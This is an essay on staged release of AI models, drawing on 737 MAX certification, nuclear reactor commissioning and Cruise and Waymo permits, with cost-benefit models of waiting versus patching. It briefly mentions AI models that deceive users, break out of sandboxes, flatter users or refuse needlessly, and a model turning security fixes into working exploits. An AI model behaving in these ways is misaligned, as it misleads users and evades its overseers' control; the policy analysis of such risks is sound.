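Unlike drug makers, aircraft manufacturers keep changing an approved design for decades, and a driverless car can get new software every few weeks. Regulators of both therefore have to decide when a changed product needs a new review, as AI regulators would. Nuclear engineers can raise a reactor's power, and with it the possible harm, in small steps, an advantage that the aircraft and driverless car industries lack.

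### How an airliner gets approved

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an airliner's design through type certification. The manufacturer and the agency first agree which safety rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each one. Engineers then analyze the design and test it on the ground and in flight, and the FAA issues a type certificate if it accepts the results. The factory needs its own approval, and every finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before it can carry passengers.

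Flight tests alone can't establish the level of safety the FAA expects. Under its guidance, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification* (Haynes, 2026) reports that the aircraft flew for more than 2,000 hours in testing before its approval in October 2026. By the rule of three, 2,000 hours without such a failure show only that the rate is probably below 1.5 per 1,000 hours. The rest of the assurance comes from analysing how parts fail and how pilots respond, and a wrong assumption in that analysis can go undetected through any realistic number of test flights.

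The FAA has too few engineers to check all this work itself, so it delegates much of it to the manufacturer's staff. It introduced the current system, Organization Designation Authorization, in 2009, partly to ease its workload, according to an audit by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). Boeing pays its employees who do this work, but they act for the FAA when they approve an analysis or inspect an aircraft.

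Delegation has an advantage, since Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than any outsider, but it also puts them in the awkward position of checking their own employer's work. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, cites a survey Boeing ran in 2016, in which 39% of the delegated employees who responded perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

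### A late change to the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was the twelfth new version of an aircraft the FAA had first certified in 1967. Boeing applied for an amended type certificate in January 2012, according to DOT OIG (2020). Under this procedure the FAA focuses on the changes, so manufacturers do not have to retest proven parts. The procedure also gives them a reason to describe their changes as small.

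Boeing had another reason to do so. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA made pilots of the previous 737 train in a simulator before flying the MAX. A simulator requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million, counting Southwest's firm orders and options.

The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which changed how it handled close to a stall, when the wings lose lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. At first, MCAS activated only at high speed, in conditions airline pilots rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS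 to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

MCAS measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air with only one of two sensors, and it could activate repeatedly. Boeing had already built a safer version for a military refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors, had less power and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

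The redesigned MCAS kept its name and purpose but could move the stabiliser four times as far. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures. The chief project engineer, who had approved the change, later told the committee's staff he hadn't known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. An AI developer could make the same mistake by giving an approved agent a more powerful tool and relying on the old safety case.

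### What the FAA did not know

Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA of the wider operating range, and that FAA staff had watched the new version in flight tests. The inspector general's findings suggest this was true but inadequate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but Boeing submitted no documents detailing it, and key certification engineers didn't know about it.

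Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot who made the request knew about it.

In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the outcome "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the result in at least six internal documents, and at least four of the delegated employees knew of it, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. In 2013, one delegated employee also agreed to a plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training.

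The rules did not require Boeing to hand over the simulator result. In an unfinished review after the first crash, the FAA found gaps in the information it had received but no breach of its regulations. DOT OIG also concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, which reflects worse on the process than a breach would have. An AI developer could likewise answer every evaluator's question truthfully and still leave out the most important result. Requiring developers to disclose any test that contradicts an assumption in the safety case would help.

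Delegating certification work to Boeing made the gaps harder to notice. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to the company. It initially kept control of the two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated their final approval in December 2016 and January 2017. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew which switches would cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on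 board.

In December, the FAA estimated that MCAS could cause 15 more fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix it. The agency allowed the MAX to keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

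Between the crashes, the FAA waited for a patch to a fault that had already killed people and did not reduce the number of passengers exposed to it. An estimate of 15 crashes should have grounded the aircraft automatically, or at least required a senior official to justify in writing why it could keep flying. The FAA's head of aviation safety later told the committee's staff he wasn't familiar with the details of the estimate.

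Boeing had also been slow to fix an alert meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed. In August 2017 the company learned that the alert did not work on most of the fleet. It planned to fix the software in 2020, when it expected to introduce the MAX 10, and did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash. A fault that is easy to patch can therefore stay in service for years if the manufacturer alone decides how urgent it is.

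### The 2020 reform and its results

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gives the FAA a say in who does delegated work, and limits the delegation of critical design features until the FAA has checked assumptions about how pilots will react. It also created an expert panel to examine delegation. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing, and the FAA accepted them all, according to the agency's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The FAA told a House committee that Congress has since extended several of the law's provisions and added yearly training for delegated staff.

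Even after the crashes, Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, according to Senate Commerce Committee investigators. The tests were part of the MAX's recertification. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reported that the inspector general wanted the agency to reform its oversight more than it had since the crashes.

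Manufacturing was also a problem. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a two-month-old 737 MAX soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The inspector general's 2024 audit found that the FAA had carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, when its policy required only 54. But inspectors largely chose what to examine based on their own experience and that day's activity on the factory floor. They seldom made unscheduled visits or came outside the weekday first shift, and the FAA kept no full record of which of Boeing's thousands of assembly processes they had already checked. The number of audits, or of AI evaluations, is a poor measure of how much of the danger anyone has examined.

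The FAA was more careful about returning authority to Boeing. It had taken back the right to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In 2024 DOT OIG criticised the FAA for having no criteria for returning this authority. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of these aircraft in alternating weeks. After eight months, the FAA had found comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own, so in July 2026 it let Boeing issue all the certificates again (FAA (2026)).

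This was a staged release of authority, and a government could use the same method with AI developers. An outside evaluator and the company's own team could take turns approving minor model updates, while the evaluator compared the results. The FAA's trial produced evidence that a promise to improve would not have, although it was imperfect because Boeing knew which weeks it was responsible for and FAA inspectors remained in its factories throughout.

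New versions of the MAX have taken much longer to approve. The MAX 7 first flew in March 2018 and was not approved until August 2026. ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026) reports that the FAA first required changes to the flight-control software, better cockpit alerts and a redesigned engine anti-ice system that would not overheat. Boeing made these worthwhile repairs before the aircraft carried any paying passengers. They added to a delay of several years, some of which was caused by the pandemic and Boeing's own technical problems.

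The reform is incomplete. The Department of Transportation's inspector general still lists its recommendation to update the rule on changed designs as open, and this is the recommendation that matters most for preventing another failure like MCAS. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026) quotes testimony that the FAA has too few inspectors to complete all its required checks.

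### What AI could take from aviation

Accident investigation was the most effective part of the system. Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators had recordings of what the aircraft and their sensors had done, and their published findings let airlines and regulators worldwide learn from both crashes. Investigators who neither built nor approved an aircraft have little reason to defend the decision to approve it.

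AI has no equivalent of aviation's accident boards, and METR and Redwood Research had only limited access when they examined the Hugging Face break-in. An AI accident board would need the legal power to obtain logs and interview staff, and developers would have to keep records that neither they nor their models could alter. The board should also examine near misses. On 28 October, the pilots of a Lion Air flight found the remedy for a fault, but the next crew never heard about it, and the same fault killed 189 people the next day.

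Aviation regulators can also count crashes and deaths per flight, whereas AI evaluators have no agreed count of serious harms. The FAA is a specialist regulator with decades of experience and was overseeing a design that changed slowly, but it still did not prevent the MCAS failure. Frontier models change much faster, and government AI institutes are newer and smaller than the FAA. One of the FAA's weaknesses was that it delegated work to staff paid by Boeing. Embedded assessments could avoid this if the developer does not pay the evaluators.

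### Starting a nuclear reactor in steps

A nuclear plant goes through commissioning before it enters regular service. Engineers first test it without fuel, so nothing radioactive can escape if something breaks. They check valves, pumps and control systems separately, put the cooling system under pressure to find leaks, and then run the main pumps until friction heats the water close to its operating temperature.

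The operator then loads the fuel and checks, among other things, that the control rods drop fast enough to shut the reactor down. To reach first criticality, it adjusts the rods and the water chemistry until the chain reaction just sustains itself. The reactor stays at very low power while physicists compare its behaviour with their calculations. The operator then raises power in steps, commonly to around 30%, 60%, 80% and 100%. At several levels it shuts down the turbine or disconnects the plant from the grid to check that the plant responds safely.

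Some transitions are hold points, where work must stop until a named person or body releases it. In many countries the nuclear regulator controls the most important ones. Finland's regulator, STUK, had to give permission before the operator of Olkiluoto 3 could load fuel, start the chain reaction or go beyond set power levels. American practice is looser. At the new Vogtle reactors in Georgia, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave one main approval before fuel loading, and its inspectors then monitored the operator's tests.

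Commissioning in steps especially suits reactors because the possible harm grows with each step. Fresh fuel is only mildly radioactive, but a reactor that has run at high power contains highly radioactive material that keeps producing heat after shutdown. Mistakes at low power are therefore much less dangerous. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while the reactor was at about 9% power. The operators misread their instruments at first but found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the core was undamaged.

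In March 1979 a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on a reactor of related design that was running close to full power. Its instruments also misled the operators, and roughly half the core melted. The reactor had finished commissioning and entered commercial service only three months earlier. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors had recognised the danger after Davis-Besse, but their warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. The industry responded by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and circulates lessons from incidents.

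### The time and cost of Olkiluoto 3

Builders began work on the Olkiluoto 3 reactor in 2005 and expected it to produce power in 2009. The operator, TVO, loaded fuel in spring 2021, started the chain reaction that December and connected the plant to the grid in March 2022. The reactor reached full power at the end of September. In October, TVO found cracks in the impellers, the rotating parts, of all four pumps that supply water to the steam generators. It found them because it was still inspecting the plant as part of testing after the reactor had reached full power. Repairs and further tests postponed regular production until April 2023.

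Estimates of the total cost run to about €11 billion, compared with a contract price of roughly €3 billion. Most of the overrun had causes other than the hold points. Commissioning with fuel took about two of the nearly eighteen years. Builders had started before the detailed design was complete, and they had trouble with concrete, welding and the digital control system. The regulator added to the delay by demanding better separation between safety and ordinary controls, but operators would want to settle that question before loading fuel. AI developers would avoid some delay by agreeing with evaluators, before a large training run starts, on what evidence a safety case needs.

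Hold points worked well in nuclear power because everyone could identify the next step and the regulator could refuse it. A frontier AI model has no natural equivalent of running a reactor at 5% power. A developer can limit the model's users, tools and running time, but the weights already contain whatever abilities training has produced.

Physicists can also predict what a reactor should do at each power level, so an unexpected reading is a reason to stop even if nothing has gone wrong. AI developers could adopt a weaker version of this rule. Before each stage they would publish forecasts of how often the model would fail in particular ways, and a large forecasting error would delay the next stage. OpenAI's simulations with replayed conversations suggest that such forecasts are often usable, though occasionally far off.

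Nuclear regulators use agreed measures of danger, including radiation doses and estimates of how often a core might melt, and the designs they oversee change slowly over decades. The American regulator keeps resident inspectors at operating plants and recovers most of its budget through fees, so the industry pays for inspection but does not choose its inspectors. A levy on AI developers could work the same way. Building comparable expertise would take longer than setting up a levy, because the nuclear regulator's expertise comes from decades of work with a few families of reactor.

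### California's permits for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three kinds of permit for automated cars. A testing permit requires a trained driver at the wheel who can take over. A driverless testing permit lets the company remove the driver if staff can communicate with the car remotely and the company has told emergency services how to deal with it. A deployment permit allows public use outside testing. To carry paying passengers, the company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates transport services.

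The three permits resemble a staged release, but the DMV relies largely on the company to certify that its car is ready and to describe the roads, speeds and weather in which it can operate. The DMV doesn't give each car a driving test of its own. Companies must also report collisions, and the DMV can suspend a permit, which gives it more power over a release than most AI evaluators have.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

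Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was one of two companies that won permission in August 2023 to run paid driverless taxis throughout San Francisco at all hours. Later that month, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed.

On the night of 2 October, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and began a standard manoeuvre to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Even an alert driver might have struggled to avoid the second impact, but most people would have checked where she was before moving again.

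Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed video only up to the car's first stop and did not mention that the car had then moved. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency more than a week later. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, later reported that staff had meant to show the video without describing it, but internet problems had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

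On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, citing the danger to the public and the misrepresentation. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations in other states and recalled the software in 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 the company admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. That December, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

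The power to suspend worked quickly, and losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines. But the DMV had to learn from another agency what had happened, and the cars stayed on the road for three weeks after the collision. Automatic access to the car's full recording would have been much safer than a meeting at which Cruise controlled what officials saw. The same applies to AI incidents, since a developer could meet SB 53's reporting deadline and still leave out a fact as important as the car dragging the pedestrian 20 feet.

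### Waymo's slower expansion

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. It opened its service to everyone in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, and added Austin and Atlanta in 2025. It has often let employees use a new service before the public. In January 2024, for example, it began driverless freeway trips around Phoenix for its employees, and it began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

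Waymo's researchers analysed the company's 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 in a peer-reviewed study, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions.

These results are very good, and they are stronger than any evidence a developer has published for the overall safety of a frontier model. Waymo employees wrote the study, but the company has to report crashes to federal regulators, so outsiders can check much of the data. Human crash rates are less certain because people don't report every crash. The mileage was about a fifth of RAND's figure for a fleet with no deaths, so the study provides much stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths.

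A system with a good average safety record can still have a dangerous fault in uncommon situations. In the autumn of 2025, the Austin school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, in some cases while children were getting on or off. The count reached about 20 by early December. The district recorded further violations after an early software fix, and Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles. Because the district had its own cameras on the buses, it could find the fault and check the repair independently of Waymo. AI developers could give hospitals, schools and security teams a similar role by letting them report failures directly to an evaluator.

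California has been trying to give its regulators options between allowing full service and suspending a permit. In April 2025 the DMV proposed rules that would require a minimum test mileage at each stage, 50,000 miles for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks. The rules would also let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, routes, speeds or operation in bad weather. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Police previously had no one to cite because the car had no driver.

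A minimum mileage requirement is a weak test by itself, since 50,000 miles without incident reveal little about rare crashes and a company could drive those miles on easy roads. The power to restrict a fleet is more useful. After the Cruise collision, for example, the DMV could have quickly banned the pull-over manoeuvre or limited the cars to quiet streets while it waited for the full recording.

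Driverless cars are closer to frontier AI than aircraft or reactors are, because they also rely on learned software that changes often. Their regulators have had an easier task, though, since a car has one main job and human drivers provide a standard for comparison. Evaluating a chatbot that both gives medical advice and writes code requires a separate measure of harm for each use, and data on how often people make similar mistakes. Federal crash investigators can also usually establish where a car was and what it hit, whereas people harmed by AI may not know that a model was involved.

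## When fixing after release is enough, and what waiting costs

Most models that go through a stage will turn out to have no serious fault. For those models the wait achieves nothing, and people go without something useful in the meantime. As with slow drug approvals, nobody can name the people who lose out. A fair comparison includes both their loss under staged release and the harm that a faulty model does under build-deploy-patch before anyone corrects it.

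### The value of one stage

Let p be the chance that a model has a serious fault, and d the chance that the stage finds it. The stage is worth its cost if

p × d × harm avoided > daily benefit lost × days of delay

The harm avoided is the harm the fault would have done after a full release, before a patch fixed it, minus the harm it does to preview users. The table uses invented figures. In the first row, p is 2%, d is 50%, the harm avoided is $10 billion, and the stage delays by 30 days a benefit worth $2 million a day. Each later row changes one of these figures.

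| Case | Expected harm avoided | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $100 million | $60 million | Wait |
| Quick patching cuts the avoidable harm to $1 billion | $10 million | $60 million | Release |
| Weaker tests find the fault only 20% of the time | $40 million | $60 million | Release |
| The model is worth $10 million a day | $100 million | $300 million | Release |

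Staging loses in three of the four rows, so the case for it is weaker than its supporters sometimes assume. The last row is plausible, since an improvement worth two cents a day to each of 500 million people is worth $10 million a day. A delay also postpones repairs. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues point out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that if a new model fixes a known security flaw, a 30-day hold leaves customers with the flaw for another month. Smaller companies may have to take engineers off other work to build a temporary fix.

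For most ordinary updates to a hosted model, fixing after release is enough. A run of needless refusals, for example, is easy to notice, does little damage and disappears when the developer restores the old version. Even for such updates, a short hold can be worthwhile if users lose very little by waiting. If OpenAI had held back the flattering version of GPT-4o for two more days, users would have gone on using a very similar model.

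Quick patching reduces harm only if the patch reaches whatever is doing the damage. When a model is good at cyberattack, the damage happens in other people's software, which the model's developer cannot patch. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarizes a test from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can therefore use a published fix to find a vulnerability before most people have installed the fix.

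The same arithmetic helps to set the length of a stage. On the starting figures, another day of waiting costs $2 million, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of finding the fault by at least one percentage point. Suppose a fault that is still hidden has the same chance of surfacing each day, and the chance of having found it reaches 50% after 30 days. The best length is then about 36 days, because each day after that adds less than one percentage point. If only $1 billion of harm is avoidable, even the first day costs more than it saves.

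The rule is much less helpful for catastrophes. If a stage had a 50% chance of finding the danger, a 1 in 10,000 chance of $10 trillion in harm would justify a wait of up to 250 days, and a 1 in 100,000 chance would justify up to 25. No existing test can distinguish these two probabilities, so the length of the wait depends on which one the user picks. Whether the developer could reverse the harm is usually easier to judge, and economists have studied how much reversibility should matter.

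### Approval, withdrawal and liability

In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) model a product that is either good or bad for society, though nobody knows which. Before launch, tests cost money and produce imperfect evidence. After launch, evidence arrives at no direct cost, perhaps at a different rate. Each day the product is on the market, society gains if it is good and loses if it is bad.

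The best policy uses three thresholds for the probability that the product is good. Suppose, for illustration, that they are 30%, 45% and 70%. The company tests the product until the probability either falls to 30%, when it gives up on the product, or reaches 70%, when it starts selling it. After that, it withdraws the product only if bad news lowers the probability to 45%. The threshold for launching is never lower than the threshold for withdrawing, so a regulator can be right to leave a product on the market that it would not yet have approved.

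In the model, an unregulated company earns the same whether its product is good or bad, so it skips the tests, launches the product immediately and never withdraws it. Liability corrects this by charging the company for as long as a bad product is on sale. If the company also captures the whole benefit of a good product, making it pay for all the harm gives it exactly the right incentives. If much of the benefit goes to other people, full liability discourages the company from developing products worth having, so the penalty should be lower.

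When a company can't capture much of a product's benefit, Henry and colleagues would drop liability and have the regulator lower its thresholds for both approval and withdrawal, so that companies keep investigating promising products. They apply this to Covid-19 vaccines, which they thought regulators should approve sooner while continuing to learn from their use. When companies capture most of the benefit, Henry and colleagues would keep both thresholds at their ideal levels and add liability.

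Many people get far more from a frontier model than they pay for it, so this is a serious argument for lenient gates. But the basic model assumes that withdrawal is free and ends the harm at once. That is roughly true of a chatbot with a personality fault. With open weights, withdrawal is impossible, and the threshold for release should presumably be much higher because later evidence can't change the outcome. The basic model also assumes that all test results are public, whereas AI developers control most of the evidence about their own models.

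Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, consider activities that are costly to undo and whose effects become clear only once they are under way. They work out when a regulator should promise never to reopen its decision. A business that has built its products on an approved model would value that promise, but a regulator of frontier models could rarely make it safely, since someone may publish a new jailbreak a week after approval.

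### How quickly to adopt a risky technology

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be dangerous. In their model, the technology makes output grow faster but may one day cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors using it can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become by then.

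A sector should adopt the new technology when the extra output it would gain now exceeds μ × λ × η × L, where μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the rate at which it arrives if it is going to happen, η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and L is the total future loss from being stuck. In one example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% a year and η is 50%, so their product is 0.5% a year. For the safest sectors, L is 50 times annual output. Even these sectors should therefore adopt the new technology at the start only if it is over 25% more productive than the old one.

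This requirement relaxes as years pass without a disaster. After 20 such years, the probability that one will ever happen falls from 20% to about 8%. Adoption should begin with the safest sectors and then usually accelerate. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

A faster-growing technology should spread more slowly, but only when the damage from a disaster would exceed the technology's output. One reason is that faster growth makes an eventual disaster worse. The other is that most of the benefit of a fast-growing technology lies far in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little of it. When the damage would be smaller, a faster-growing technology should spread faster.

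In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they count only the damage they would suffer themselves. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since a use that is disastrous for the public, such as spreading disinformation, can be profitable for the company. A tax on each sector could correct this exactly, but the government would need to know a lot about each one. A simpler policy is to let low-risk sectors adopt freely and make high-risk sectors wait until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some version of this policy always improves on having no regulation. The policy resembles a staged release that allows one use at a time, such as letting an AI system draft letters long before it can run a power station.

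The 40 and 60 years are illustrations and depend heavily on the inputs. The 20%, for example, comes from doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk. A more important assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment rests on the opposite view, that people learn things from using the technology that they can't learn by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that if early use does teach people something, adopting the technology in a few sectors as an experiment may be justified, which is close to the case for a limited preview.

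### Rivals that do not wait

Frazier and Rozenshtein support government review before release, but they concede that a developer who takes part will ship later than one who doesn't. When developers are competing to release quickly, this delay could lead a careful developer to lose customers, staff and investment to a careless one.

Much of that penalty falls on the developer rather than the public. If customers spend a month with a rival's equally good model, the developer loses sales but society loses very little. Because the developer loses more from waiting than the public does, there is good reason not to let it decide how long the stage lasts. A rival's release can also reduce the benefit of waiting. If criminals can already get the same help with cyberattacks elsewhere, holding back one more model prevents little misuse. It is still worth checking whether that model deceives its users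 or breaks out of its sandbox, because a rival's release doesn't fix those faults.

*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models how competition affects companies' own research into harm. Money spent on this research reduces the chance that the product succeeds. When several companies compete for a whole market, each spends less on the research than a monopolist would. The total can still be higher because more companies are looking, especially when luck largely decides who wins, since spending a little less on the product then matters less. This is somewhat reassuring, but the model assumes that any harm a company discovers becomes public. AI developers often keep such findings private, so several companies may each do a little of the same research.

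The model also shows a problem with relying on penalties after release. Fines and bans that lead the regulator to make the right decisions about products on the market leave companies with no reason to look for harm beforehand. A company that finds harm faces a fine, which it may avoid by not looking. Figueroa and colleagues assume that the regulator can't investigate until a product is on sale. A gate before release removes that restriction by letting evaluators look for harm whether or not the developer wants to.

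A common waiting period would deal with much of the competitive problem because, as Hayes and colleagues note, a delay that applies to everyone doesn't by itself change who is ahead. The delay can also be fairly short, like GPT-5.6's preview of just under two weeks. At the invented $2 million a day, two weeks would cost $28 million. With a 2% chance of a $10 billion fault, a stage of that length would need only a 14% chance of finding the fault to cover its cost. A preview with a handful of partners might reach 14% for some faults, but probably not for one that is rare or slow to appear.

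### Open-weight models outside the rules

Even if every company with a hosted model waited, developers of open-weight models might not. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the release of each major open model and that of the first public closed model with the same score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open model, and the gap had grown to 93 days. On a different index, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

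The gap is wider for cyberattack, the ability that has led to most of the restrictions so far. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar figure for GLM-5.3 in October. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then found that the open model matched the closed one, which was from June, on three new simulated networks, so the gap had roughly held.

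Based on these figures, restricting a dangerous ability is probably useful for only about half a year. After that, an attacker can probably get something similar without safeguards, and a longer restriction would mostly inconvenience honest users. A 30-day stage fits well within that limit. It also gives defenders a month with better tools than attackers have, which helps if they use it to make repairs.

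Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the American framework for reviewing models lets companies voluntarily submit closed models but does not restrict open models after their release. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that this could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, replied in effect that a voluntary arrangement with American developers was never the right tool for Chinese models, and that restrictions on their use were a separate negotiation.

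Hoefer is right about the tool, but the exemption still leaves out the models that most need a stage before publication, because nobody can recall published weights. A purely American rule would also leave out the leading open models. It would cover Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model on Raschka's index, which was 175 days behind at its release, but exempt the stronger Chinese model. China would have to take part, or developers would have to adopt the practice themselves, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3.

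Delaying the release of open models also delays their benefits. AISI notes that open models let organisations keep their data private. They are also cheap to run. A long simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with the closed models it was tested against. Most open models fall far short of any dangerous threshold, so there is no good reason to delay their release.

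### Early access as a favour

A preview gives some organisations a tool that their competitors can't have. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that about 20 companies got the model first, all with the government's approval. The Information quoted a memo in which Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". A bank with a month's head start could find holes in its systems before its rivals found theirs, or launch a better product. Officials could also make these choices for political reasons, as the Center for American Progress warned.

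OpenAI objected publicly that this kind of process keeps the best tools from users. The objection could still be right, even though the company had an interest in selling sooner.

Ending government involvement wouldn't end the favouritism, because developers already give selected customers early access for commercial reasons. It would be better to limit the advantage of being in the preview. Preview users could agree to use the model only for testing and for repairing their own systems until everyone else had it. The developer or the government could also publish the requirements for joining and draw lots among the applicants who meet them, which would make the preview's users a little more like the public and the results more informative. If a model is dangerous in the wrong hands, applicants would still need some vetting before the lottery, and the people who vet them will always have some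 power to help their friends.

### Strong models kept in-house

A longer wait before public release gives developers more reason to keep their best models for in-house research. The published gaps between open and closed models exclude these unreleased models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

The wait should therefore begin when staff start to use the model for real work, with an outside evaluator watching. If some of this period counted towards the wait for public release, the developer would lose less from the delay, and evaluators would have evidence from real tasks. The period should count only towards testing for faults that staff are likely to reveal. For example, programmers at an AI company can show how an agent behaves with access to code, but very little about how the model talks to teenagers.

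### False assurance from a passed test

A passed test can make people less careful. On the starting figures, passing the stage lowers a model's chance of a serious fault from 2% to about 1%, but customers who hear only that the model passed may treat the risk as zero. They might give the model wider permissions, or the developer might spend less on monitoring.

A fairly small increase in harm from misplaced confidence would cancel the stage's benefit. Without the stage, the expected harm is 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million. With it, the chance that a fault exists and escapes detection is 1%, so the expected harm is $100 million, and the delay adds $60 million, for a total of $160 million. If misplaced confidence raised the harm from a missed fault by 40%, to $14 billion, the total would be $200 million, the same as without the stage.

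Evaluators can reduce this danger by reporting what a passed evaluation doesn't establish. AISI, for instance, warns that its simulated networks lack active defenders and that it probably slightly underestimated what the open models could do. A developer should also keep monitoring as closely as it did during the preview for some time after widening access, since any remaining faults are ones the preview didn't find.

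The law can also encourage or discourage false assurance, depending on whether official approval protects a company from lawsuits. Henry and colleagues describe how the US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that approval shielded the maker of a medical device, and in 2009 that it did not shield the maker of a drug. In their model, such protection is justified only when a good product benefits the public far more than it benefits the company. Some AI models may meet that condition, but a developer that could no longer be sued after passing a gate would have less reason to keep looking for faults that everyone had missed.
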